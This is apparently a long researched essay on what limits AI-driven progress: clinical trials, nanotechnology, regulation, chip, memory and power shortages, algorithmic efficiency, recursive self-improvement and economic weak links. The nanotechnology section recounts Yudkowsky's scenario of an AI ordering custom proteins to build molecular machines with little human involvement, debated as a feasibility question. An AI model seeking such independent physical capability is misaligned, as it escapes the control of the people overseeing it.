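So far AI seems to have improved drug safety more than effectiveness. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that nearly 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules pass Phase I, compared with 40 to 65 percent historically. About 40 percent succeed in Phase II, which tests whether a drug works, a rate it describes as no better than average. One explanation is that most of these drugs act on well-understood targets, where safety problems are rarer to begin with. IQVIA (2026) found a lower but still good Phase I success rate of 75 percent for AI-assisted drugs at small companies.

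Whether a 40 percent success rate in Phase II is an improvement depends on what it is compared with. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* puts the rate for AI-focused companies at 45 percent and the industry average at 29 percent. But BioSpace reports that such companies had completed only ten trials by late 2025, and four successes in ten would be compatible with a true rate from about 17 to 69 percent.

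If the improvements are real, they will mainly increase the number of drugs, and each successful drug will take as long as before. With success rates of 85 percent in Phase I and 40 percent in Phase II, the overall chance of approval would rise from 8 to 18 percent. A company would then have to start with five or six candidates for each drug it brought to market, instead of about 13.

Better candidates also save time when it takes several attempts to find a treatment for a disease. Companies spent $42.5 billion on more than 1,000 trials of Alzheimer's drugs between 1995 and 2021, 57 percent of it on Phase III, according to Swissinfo's *AI’s next pharma challenge*. They usually learned that an idea was wrong only after years of testing. An AI that could recognise a bad target in advance might save decades.

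Today's animal tests are poor at predicting whether a drug will work in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* traced treatments for sudden injuries that had been tested in rodents. Of the 83 drugs that reached human trials with classifiable outcomes, only three were new drugs that regulators approved for the same use, and four more succeeded with caveats. If AI helped biologists build models of human tissue that predicted much better than mice do, it would probably save more time than any speedup in drug design.

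By early 2026 American regulators had not approved any drug discovered by AI. The most advanced such drug, for a lung disease, went from target to candidate in 18 months, and patients' breathing improved in a Phase II trial. But Singh (2026) points out in *AI in drug discovery* that the trial had only 71 participants. He adds that in several partnerships announced at more than $5 billion, the drug company paid only 2 percent up front and promised the rest if the drugs succeeded. In September Primack and Rychlewski (2026) still reported that *AI is not yet driving drug development*.

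### How short could a trial be?

A trial needs fewer patients when the drug works very well. In a standard comparison of two groups, each group needs about 16/d² people, where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the normal spread between patients. A trial therefore needs 800 people in total for a weak drug (d = 0.2) but only 50 for a strong one (d = 0.8). If hospitals can recruit 50 patients a month, the first trial takes 16 months to fill and the second takes one. IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) reports a median recruitment time of more than 16 months in 2025. This supports Amodei's claim that trials take so long largely because most drugs barely work.

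A more effective drug is no easier to test for safety. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, researchers must give the drug to about 3,000 people. If the side effect takes three years to appear, they must also wait three years.

Better organisation could also save a lot of time. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* uses data from a shared trial of treatments for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, in which several drugs are compared with the same placebo group. It assumes that a combined Phase II and III trial of one drug takes 37 months, while separate trials usually take 6.7 years. Each patient is followed for only six of those 37 months. Much of the rest is spent setting up the trial, finding patients and analysing the results. Marty Makary, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), estimated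 that paperwork and data transfers take up almost half the time between a Phase I trial and the application for approval (Swissinfo). An AI would not need new insight into biology to shorten these delays.

Testing more drugs in parallel produces more answers per year, but each answer takes as long as before, and trials soon run out of patients. About 30,000 Americans have ALS. If a tenth of them joined trials with 160 participants per drug, researchers could test about 19 drugs at once. Vert already worries that there won't be enough patients to test all the drug candidates AI sends into trials.

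COVID vaccines show how fast vaccine development can go. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorised it in December, nine months after the first volunteer was injected. Amodei thinks approval should have taken about two months. But the pandemic made the trials quicker, because so many people were catching the virus that researchers could soon compare infections in the vaccinated and placebo groups.

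Testing a drug against ageing could take far longer. Amodei hopes for a reliable biological marker that doctors could measure within months to see whether a person was ageing more slowly. To confirm that the marker predicts lifespan, researchers would have to follow people until many of them had died, although animal studies and stored blood samples from old studies would help. Amodei admits that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within ten years, we might not know it by then.

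### Could molecular machines avoid the wait?

A superintelligence might try to escape the limits of ordinary laboratories and factories through molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s. Tiny machines would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right positions to bond, a process called mechanosynthesis. A "nanofactory" that worked this way could copy itself, then both factories could copy themselves, and so on.

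Eliezer Yudkowsky has used this idea to argue that an AI could become powerful very quickly. In his scenario, the AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, has the proteins mixed to form simple molecular machines, and uses those to build stronger ones. If each step worked the first time, the AI would need very little help from slow human institutions.

titotal, the pseudonym of a physicist who simulates materials, argues in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) that the steps would not work the first time. A group of researchers began planning a diamond-based nanofactory in the early 2000s and hoped to sell one by 2030. Almost all their work was theoretical. In one simulation, a tool tip tried to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, but in four out of five attempts the atoms came away with the tip. The one experimental team abandoned diamond after ten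 months, because it could not see the surface well enough to tell whether an attempt had worked. No calculation had warned of that.

titotal guessed in 2023 that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current pace, if they were possible at all. AI would speed this up, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment had failed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, replied that the pace of human research was the wrong comparison and asked whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory in a few years. He put the chance at about 50 percent for some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only 5 percent for one made of diamond-like material. titotal thought the superintelligences would probably fail, because relying on human laboratory workers would limit them to a human pace, and building an automated laboratory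 would take years. Kokotajlo answered that people who simply followed an AI's instructions could work much faster than they do now, and that building the laboratory might take less than a year. Both admitted they were guessing.

Drexler disagrees with titotal about what the main obstacle is. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechologies*, he argues that AI has solved the problem of designing proteins, which he proposed in 1981 as the first step. He expects a long series of further steps, through several generations of materials and devices, but writes that "design will again be the bottleneck". If he is right, a superintelligence would speed up the whole series. OpenAI's results support him on the first step, though binding to a target is much simpler than building something.

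Laboratory work has advanced since that exchange. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had used mechanical force to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on a silicon surface. They placed the first pair where they wanted it in 184 of 197 attempts. They also arranged nine pairs in an X and added second pairs on top of earlier ones to make four-atom chains. The team works for the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies and includes Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, the theorists who led the nanofactory project.

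This largely answers the old objection that atoms would stick to any tool used to place them. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) explains that the carbon pair starts as part of the tool and bonds to the surface, and its link to the tool breaks as the tool pulls away. A companion paper by Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, describes a tool that removes silicon atoms. With a germanium atom at its centre, the tool often left carbon behind instead. After the team replaced the germanium with carbon and shortened the tool's legs, the tool removed silicon in all 100 attempts at -196°C.

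titotal had called the field "fairly dead", which is no longer true, but a nanofactory is still very far away. At the success rate for the first carbon pair, about one sequence of 100 placements in a thousand would contain no mistakes, so builders would need a way to correct errors. Blue and colleagues have made a start by removing stray atoms. Speed is a bigger problem. At one pair per second, a single tool would take about 800 trillion years to place a gram of carbon. Only enormous numbers of tools working in parallel could make useful amounts, and nobody has shown how to build those.

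The new results support both sides of the argument about bottlenecks. A small design change turned an unreliable tool into one that never failed in the tests, and a brilliant chemist could supply that kind of improvement. But the team also needed years of practical work to learn how to prepare the surface and see what had happened to it. A superintelligence would probably need far fewer experiments than people have needed, but these results give no reason to think it could do without them.

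### Rules, and the pressure to relax them

People impose some delays deliberately. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and users demand evidence of reliability. They cite a program that many American hospitals relied on for warnings of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Independent researchers found that it had missed two-thirds of cases.

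Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are much more open to very fast growth. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), they review nine arguments against it and find most of them unlikely to be decisive, but they list how strongly governments will respond among the main open questions. Governments could limit the training of AI models or forbid AI to do particular jobs, and either could slow growth greatly even if the technology worked.

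The usual reply is that competition gradually weakens such rules. If one country's economy grew by 30 percent a year while another held its growth to 2 percent, the first economy's size relative to the second would increase more than elevenfold in a decade. A government that cared about its army or tax revenue would find that hard to accept. Companies face similar pressure when a rival can offer the same service at a tenth of the price.

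There are signs of this in medicine. China has attracted many early-stage trials because it can run them faster and more cheaply, and the FDA has announced a pilot programme to test whether AI can speed up such trials in the United States (Swissinfo). IQVIA reports that regulators in several places are trying to shorten their reviews, partly to make their countries more competitive.

But competition between countries has sometimes taken decades to change their policies. France has generated most of its electricity from nuclear power since the 1980s, yet many of its neighbours still restricted or abandoned it. France's advantage was modest, and its neighbours could buy gas or coal instead. Rules against AI would be harder to maintain if AI's advantage were as large as Erdil and Besiroglu think possible. They might last longest in fields such as medicine and law, where a country can keep its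 own procedures without falling far behind in other fields.

### Changing how people work

Even with permission, organisations take time to use a new technology well. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to the electric motor. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big improvements came about 40 years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor and stood wherever the work required.

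People have taken up AI much faster than that. In surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, the share of American adults under 65 who used generative AI rose from 45 percent in August 2024 to 55 percent a year later. Only about 20 percent had used a personal computer three years after the first mass-market models came out. In the European Union, the share of firms with at least ten employees that used AI rose from 8 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2025, according to Eurostat. An AstraZeneca executive told reporters in November 2026 that the drug company was using AI in every part of its research and development (Ya Libnan).

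These figures count anyone who uses AI, however little. Bick and his colleagues found that American workers used it for only 5.7 percent of their working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1 percent nine months earlier. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people try a tool long before they reorganise their work around it. However, the models of 2025 could not do most jobs from start to finish. If an AI could, its owners could start new firms instead of waiting for old ones to reorganise. The new firms would still need customers who trusted them and, in many industries, licences.

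## Which shortages hold back AI computing today, and can better software get round them?

In late 2026, AI developers cannot buy as many chips as they want, even though sales are growing fast. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with about six times in 2023, according to *Data Insights*, a series of short findings by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap before NVIDIA began to record sales of its Rubin chips.

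The world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips account for most of the difference. An agent writes its text piece by piece, and the chip has to read much of the model from memory for each piece, so faster memory can help more than faster arithmetic. Epoch AI expects growth in the capacity to run agents to slow.

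### Machines, factories and packaging

To make an AI chip, a factory prints circuits on silicon discs called wafers and cuts the wafers into processors. Another plant then joins the processors to stacks of memory in a single package. Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains.

The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. It sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026 for about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML had already planned to increase capacity by 30 percent for 2028. It now expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, and International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) reports that the company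 is looking for ways to expand further.

On December 4, C.C. Wei, who runs the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told customers at a ceremony in Arizona that he had no more wafers to share. Half joking, he blamed the companies that make chip tools, whose bosses were in the audience. UDN's *台積電董座魏哲家：沒有多餘晶圓了*, a Taiwanese report on the speech, adds that the toolmakers are short of memory and power-management chips because AI customers have reserved so much of the supply. This shortage is slowing production of the tools needed to make more chips.

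The chipmakers' own caution, which Wei did not mention, is another cause of the shortage. TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips, yet it and the main memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. They were wary because customers had first cancelled orders during the pandemic and then placed duplicate ones to secure supply, which led chipmakers to build too much. A new factory takes two to four years to build, so the low investment in 2023 and 2024 still limits supply. By late 2025 the lines making the newest AI chips were running at or above their planned capacity, partly because TSMC had put off maintenance.

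Predictions of when the shortage will end have also moved later. In April 2026, Wei expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027. By October, ASML's largest customers expected demand to exceed supply until at least the end of 2028.

Until recently, AI companies could get more chips without waiting for new factories by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 percent of the advanced processors that factories made in 2025, so in principle they could have taken eight times as many. But they already used more than 90 percent of the advanced packaging capacity, and could get more of it only if somebody expanded it.

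TSMC's packaging capacity grew quickly, from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put it at over 106,000 in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. But packaging remains tight. Some tools now take eight months to arrive, and each Rubin chip may need up to seven times as much testing as NVIDIA's chips of two generations earlier. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* still describes packaging as a bottleneck in December.

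### Memory

The longest shortage is probably in memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which stacks ordinary memory chips (DRAM) so that the processor can read them very fast. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make almost all of it. It uses three to four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as standard memory, according to CNAS, and in the past decade engineers have found few ways to fit more memory on a wafer.

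AI companies can't get much more memory by outbidding other buyers. AI data centres will use roughly 70 percent of the world's DRAM in 2026, according to projections in Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026). Even if AI companies bought the rest, leaving none for phones, cars or laptops, their supply would rise by only about 43 percent.

SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply until 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). According to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026), the company has already signed long-term contracts for more than half of its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028, and one new $13 billion plant will not open until 2030.

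A company that sells memory has an interest in predicting a long shortage, because customers who fear one sign long contracts at high prices. The industry also has a history of overbuilding. It had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, and repeated gluts bankrupted most of them. Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that the present boom could also end in overcapacity. The surviving producers fear another glut, so they are slow to build, which prolongs the shortage.

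### Electricity and the grid

In 2024 and 2025, AI companies ran short of power more often than chips. CNAS concluded in May 2026 that chips had become the tighter limit overall, although individual companies differed. The two shortages affect each other, because a company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, and chipmakers then see less reason to expand.

In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres' electricity use would rise from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 945 in 2030. It estimated that grid problems could delay about 20 percent of planned data centre projects.

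Power grids take longer to expand than data centres take to build. Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The IEA found that a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight years, and that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power, as Elon Musk's xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

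The IEA projects that data centres' total electricity use will slightly more than double between 2024 and 2030, which does not fit with present growth in chip sales. Leading chips do about 40 percent more computing per watt each year. If the computing power sold kept growing 2.5 times a year, each year's new chips would need about 1.8 times as much electricity as the previous year's. After five years, the new chips would need 18 times as much. Data centres could not run all those chips on the electricity the IEA projects. Either chip sales will slow sharply before 2030, or companies will find much more electricity than the agency expected.

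### Money

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, most of it in AI. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that by the third quarter their investment would exceed the cash from their operations. They would then have to borrow or use up savings to keep expanding.

AI developers also depend on outside money. Their revenue has grown about threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors still pay for most of the developers' spending. Developers' budgets therefore depend largely on how much investors expect AI to earn later.

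Money does not seem to be the tightest limit at present, because buyers are offering more of it than chipmakers can turn into chips. But for sales of computing power to grow 2.5 times a year, spending must rise by 68 percent a year, given that the computing power a dollar buys has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. If the five companies' investment grew that fast, it would reach about $5.5 trillion in 2030, or roughly 4 percent of the world's output. Investors might pay that if AI earned enough, but they could also change their minds within weeks, while a chip factory takes years to plan and build.

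Leading AI developers can grow faster than the market for a while by buying a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that its spending is growing fourfold a year. Two more years at that pace would bring its spending to about $640 billion a year, nearly as much as the five cloud companies together planned to invest in 2026.

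### Can better algorithms do the work of more chips?

Developers can also use their existing chips better by improving algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. If it doubles, a company can train an equally good model with half the chips, or a better one with the same number. Improvements can come from better model designs, training methods and, on some definitions, data.

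*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of many tests into one scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, after two years a developer could train a model that would once have needed 36 times as many chips. Other estimates range from about threefold to tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues use a cautious figure of three, along with 1.5 for better chips and 2.5 for higher spending. Multiplied together, these increase effective computing power about tenfold a year, or about 4.5-fold if spending doesn't grow.

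These estimates depend on the amount of computing that companies used to train their models, which outsiders mostly have to guess. Cunningham and colleagues warn that data on models released since 2024 are especially scarce and uncertain.

A simpler measure is how long it takes to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut this training time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, roughly as fast as chip sales are growing. But because the measure only tests whether a model can match an old, small one, it misses improvements that help only larger models or other skills.

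### Finding better algorithms takes chips too

Testing an idea for a better algorithm usually means training models. Small models take little computing to train, but an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs accounted for only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Most of the rest went on experiments and on models the company never released. Even if AI supplied a million researchers, a shortage of chips for experiments could still hold them all back.

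How much this would slow them depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits overall progress, but if it is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing smaller experiments or dropping bad ideas before testing them.

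Economists often describe this with the formula

research output = (½Lʳ + ½Eʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here L is the amount of research work, E is the computing available for experiments, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Today's values of L and E are both 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(L × E). The halves mean that both inputs matter equally at the start. In the table, computing stays fixed and only research work increases.

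| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the research work | With 1,000 times | With unlimited research work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between research work and computing power is 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers would only double the pace of research without more chips. If it is 2.6, a thousand times as much research work would speed up research 330-fold with the same chips.

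Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If companies could easily replace one with the other, they should have shifted strongly towards computing when it became cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. In the first model, the companies did shift this way, and the estimated elasticity was about 2.6.

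Their second model allowed for the growing size of experiments. If a useful test has to be about as large as the best current models, a company with 100 times the computing may still run no more tests than before, because each test has also become 100 times larger. In this model, the elasticity was close to zero. So, based on the same companies' records, the answer could fall in either the top or the bottom row of the table, depending on how large an experiment must be to be informative.

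The truth probably lies between the two. Researchers learn from small models, or they would not train so many, but they keep finding that some results do not carry over to larger ones. Clever AI systems doing research might get better at predicting which results will. Nobody can tell how much better from the records of four companies in years when people did nearly all the research.

### Would AI research speed itself up?

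Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call those earlier findings inconclusive and approach the problem from another direction. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of human researchers and chips stopped growing. Their condition is that the product of three numbers must exceed 1:

- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort
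- the increase in effective research effort from a slightly better AI
- the increase in AI's abilities from slightly more efficient algorithms

The paper measures AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes the return to research 1. Past models suggest that the last number in the product is 6.5 when abilities are measured on this index. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

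To see how close AI has come, Cunningham and colleagues look at a 16-point rise between two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start, AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Later, Anthropic's staff said in a survey that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, well below the threshold of 15 percent, which would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. They say the survey figure is probably too high, but that the benefit of each extra point has been rising.

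The threshold moves a lot if we choose other published estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research, if research effort triples each year | Threshold for each extra point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 1 | 15 percent |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9 percent |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7 percent |

Ho, Denain and colleagues' sixfold estimate puts the threshold almost exactly at the calculated gain of 9 percent, and a tenfold estimate puts it below that. But research effort may have grown more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If total effort had grown sixfold a year, a sixfold gain in efficiency would put the threshold back at 15 percent. And if AI had made Anthropic's staff only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4 percent per point, below every threshold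 in the table.

A shortage of chips could also stop an acceleration that had already begun. Some algorithms save much more computing in large models than in small ones. A study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best new ideas work only at ever larger scales, progress would stall soon after the supply of chips stopped growing. But researchers may have found such ideas because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed number, they would look harder for ideas that don't need more.

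AI may also be good at improving only some parts of a training system. If one process uses half the computing, Amdahl's law implies that cutting that process's computing to almost nothing would make the whole system only about twice as efficient. Similarly, a program that already uses half of a chip's potential can improve at most twofold.

AI companies could answer much of this themselves. They could randomly assign some research teams twice the chips and others twice the staff, then compare what the teams discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment but note that it would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both, which would be cheaper still.

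## Why might a mostly automated economy still grow slowly?

Even if AI companies got all the chips they wanted and machines took over most of the world's work, many economists would expect fairly slow growth because of weak links. These are tasks that are essential to production but improve slowly, which holds back total output.

The usual illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which launched on a very cold morning in January 1986. The cold had made the rubber seals in its booster rockets, known as O-rings, too stiff to close the joints. Hot gas leaked out and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of an economics journal, describes how the accident helped inspire a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, in which one weak step can spoil a whole product.

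When one step of production holds back the rest, an economy can move workers to that step, pay more for it or redesign the product to need less of it. The better these adjustments work, the less that step limits growth.

Jones also points to computers, which have become about 100 million times more powerful since the early 1970s while American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year. If a lack of computing had been the main constraint on the economy, growth should have jumped. But *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) offers another explanation for the steady growth. Good ideas get harder to find, so electricity, antibiotics and the internet may each have only kept growth from slowing. If so, we can infer little from the steady 2 percent about how much weak links limit growth.

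### Cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did in Beethoven's time, while factory workers produce far more per hour. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or few people would become musicians, so concerts get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this cost disease. If people keep buying such services, a growing share of spending goes to the sectors that improve slowly.

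For example, suppose 50 of an economy's 100 workers make goods, the other 50 are nurses, and people always want goods and nursing in the same proportion. When goods workers become more productive, some of them have to become nurses to keep that proportion.

| Output per goods worker | Workers in nursing | Total output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 1 |
| 10 | 91 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 99 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 2 |

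The first tenfold improvement raises total output by 82 percent, and the second by only 9 percent. People in this economy get richer, but growth slows as nearly everyone moves into the job that isn't improving.

The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) makes a similar argument about real economies. In its forecast, AI does little for productivity in care, construction and hospitality. AI might double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, but these make up only about 20 percent of the American and British economies, so the doubling would raise total output by 20 percent. This estimate is generous because it values the extra output at the old prices. If people wanted everything in fixed proportions, as in the nursing example, the gain would be 11 percent.

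Computers show signs of cost disease. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Businesses bought much more computing power, but its price fell faster than the quantity rose. Most of these data predate the boom in AI data centres, which could push the share back up for a while.

### What happens when some tasks become free

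Economists usually describe weak links with the formula that the previous section used for researchers and chips:

output = (a₁Y₁ʳ + a₂Y₂ʳ + …)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Each Y is how much of one task gets done, each a is a fixed weight, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In competitive markets, each term's share of the sum in brackets equals that task's share of total costs.

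If σ is below 1, r is negative. Now suppose AI makes some tasks free, so that people can have unlimited amounts of them. An unlimited quantity raised to a negative power is zero, so the terms for those tasks disappear. If they made up a share s of costs, the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old value. As long as the inputs to the other tasks stay fixed, this multiplies output by

(1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is one half, this is 1/(1 − s). Output then rises by about 5 percent if 5 percent of costs become free, doubles if half do, and rises tenfold if 90 percent do. This is Amdahl's law again, with shares of cost in place of shares of time.

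| Share of costs that becomes free | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| 50 percent | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90 percent | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

At σ = 1 or above, making even one task free would make output unlimited.

The bottom row shows how much the results depend on σ. Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 draft uses 0.3, the average in a review of many studies of how easily businesses substitute machines for workers. Other recent studies find 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits because they include cases in which businesses automated whole tasks. But all the studies measured responses to modest changes in wages and prices. Nobody has seen an economy in which half of all costs disappeared, so we don't know whether σ would stay the same.

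At these low values of σ, even extensive automation has modest effects. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if it is 0.3. The March draft also covers unlimited AI that does half of all paid work. That work accounts for a third of total costs, and automating it would raise output by only 18 percent. In Jones's published essay, as Conversable Economist reports, replacing half of all inputs raises output by 19 percent, which matches a σ of 0.2.

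The same formula gives much larger losses when a task breaks down. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, highlights two figures from the newest version of Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which the National Bureau of Economic Research released on November 23. Both figures are for tasks worth 1 percent of GDP. If those tasks become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1 percent, but if they become a tenth as productive, output immediately falls by 68 percent. That fall also matches a σ of 0.2, while the March draft's 0.3 would give a fall of 39 percent. Neely's real examples include a faulty router at one radio facility in Arkansas, which grounded flights across the United States in November. Weak links could therefore delay the benefits of AI without delaying the damage from an attack on the power grid or the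 banks.

### From theory to simulation

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017), brought cost disease into the debate about AI. It argues that growth may depend more on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" than on what we are good at. In its model, machines gradually take over tasks but don't get better at the ones they already do. Bottlenecks can hold growth down for a long time, but growth can become explosive if AI automates all tasks in both production and research.

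In 2024 Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu extended earlier models of automation to include machines that keep improving. In their model, machines' share of income rises as they take over new tasks and falls as they get cheaper at old ones, so an economy can grow steadily for decades with automation far from complete. The model fits the historical record better than earlier ones, but it left open how fast automation had been.

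Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti tried to measure past automation using official data on American business from 1950 to 2023, along with data on farming, computers, cars, retail and software. No agency records which tasks machines do, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American business in 1950, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

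Jones and Tonetti also assumed that businesses tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. From all this, they calculated that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would have grown at least 87 percent less. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of all past economic growth to automation.

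Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of automation "heroic", and the results depend heavily on it. If machines had actually taken over tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the calculated gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

To look ahead, they built a model in which research makes machines better, better machines take over more tasks (including research tasks), and the extra output pays for more research. But new ideas get harder to find as old ones accumulate, which works against this growth. One scenario continues the pattern of American business since 1950. In the other, machines at every task improve as fast as those in the computer industry did, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones calls this scenario "Moore's Law everywhere," after the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

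The March draft said its numbers might change, and they did. The table compares the draft with slides Jones presented in February and May.

| Income per person compared with the old trend | February | March | May |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past pattern, 2040 | 4 percent higher | 3 percent higher | 4 percent higher |
| Past pattern, 2080 | 55 percent higher | 35 percent higher | 38 percent higher |
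| Moore's law everywhere, 2040 | No figure | 2.4 times as high | 3.2 times as high |
| Moore's law everywhere, 2050 | No figure | 7.4 times as high | 23.5 times as high |

In the May figures, growth in 2040 is 2.3 percent a year if the past pattern continues and 13 percent if Moore's law applies everywhere. Between March and May, the slow scenario's figure for 2040 barely changed, but the fast scenario's figure for 2050 more than tripled, so we shouldn't take the fast scenario's exact figures seriously. It also starts from growth of 4.7 percent in 2020, far above the United States average. The fast scenario is more useful for showing that weak links can delay an explosion in growth by decades even when machines improve very fast.

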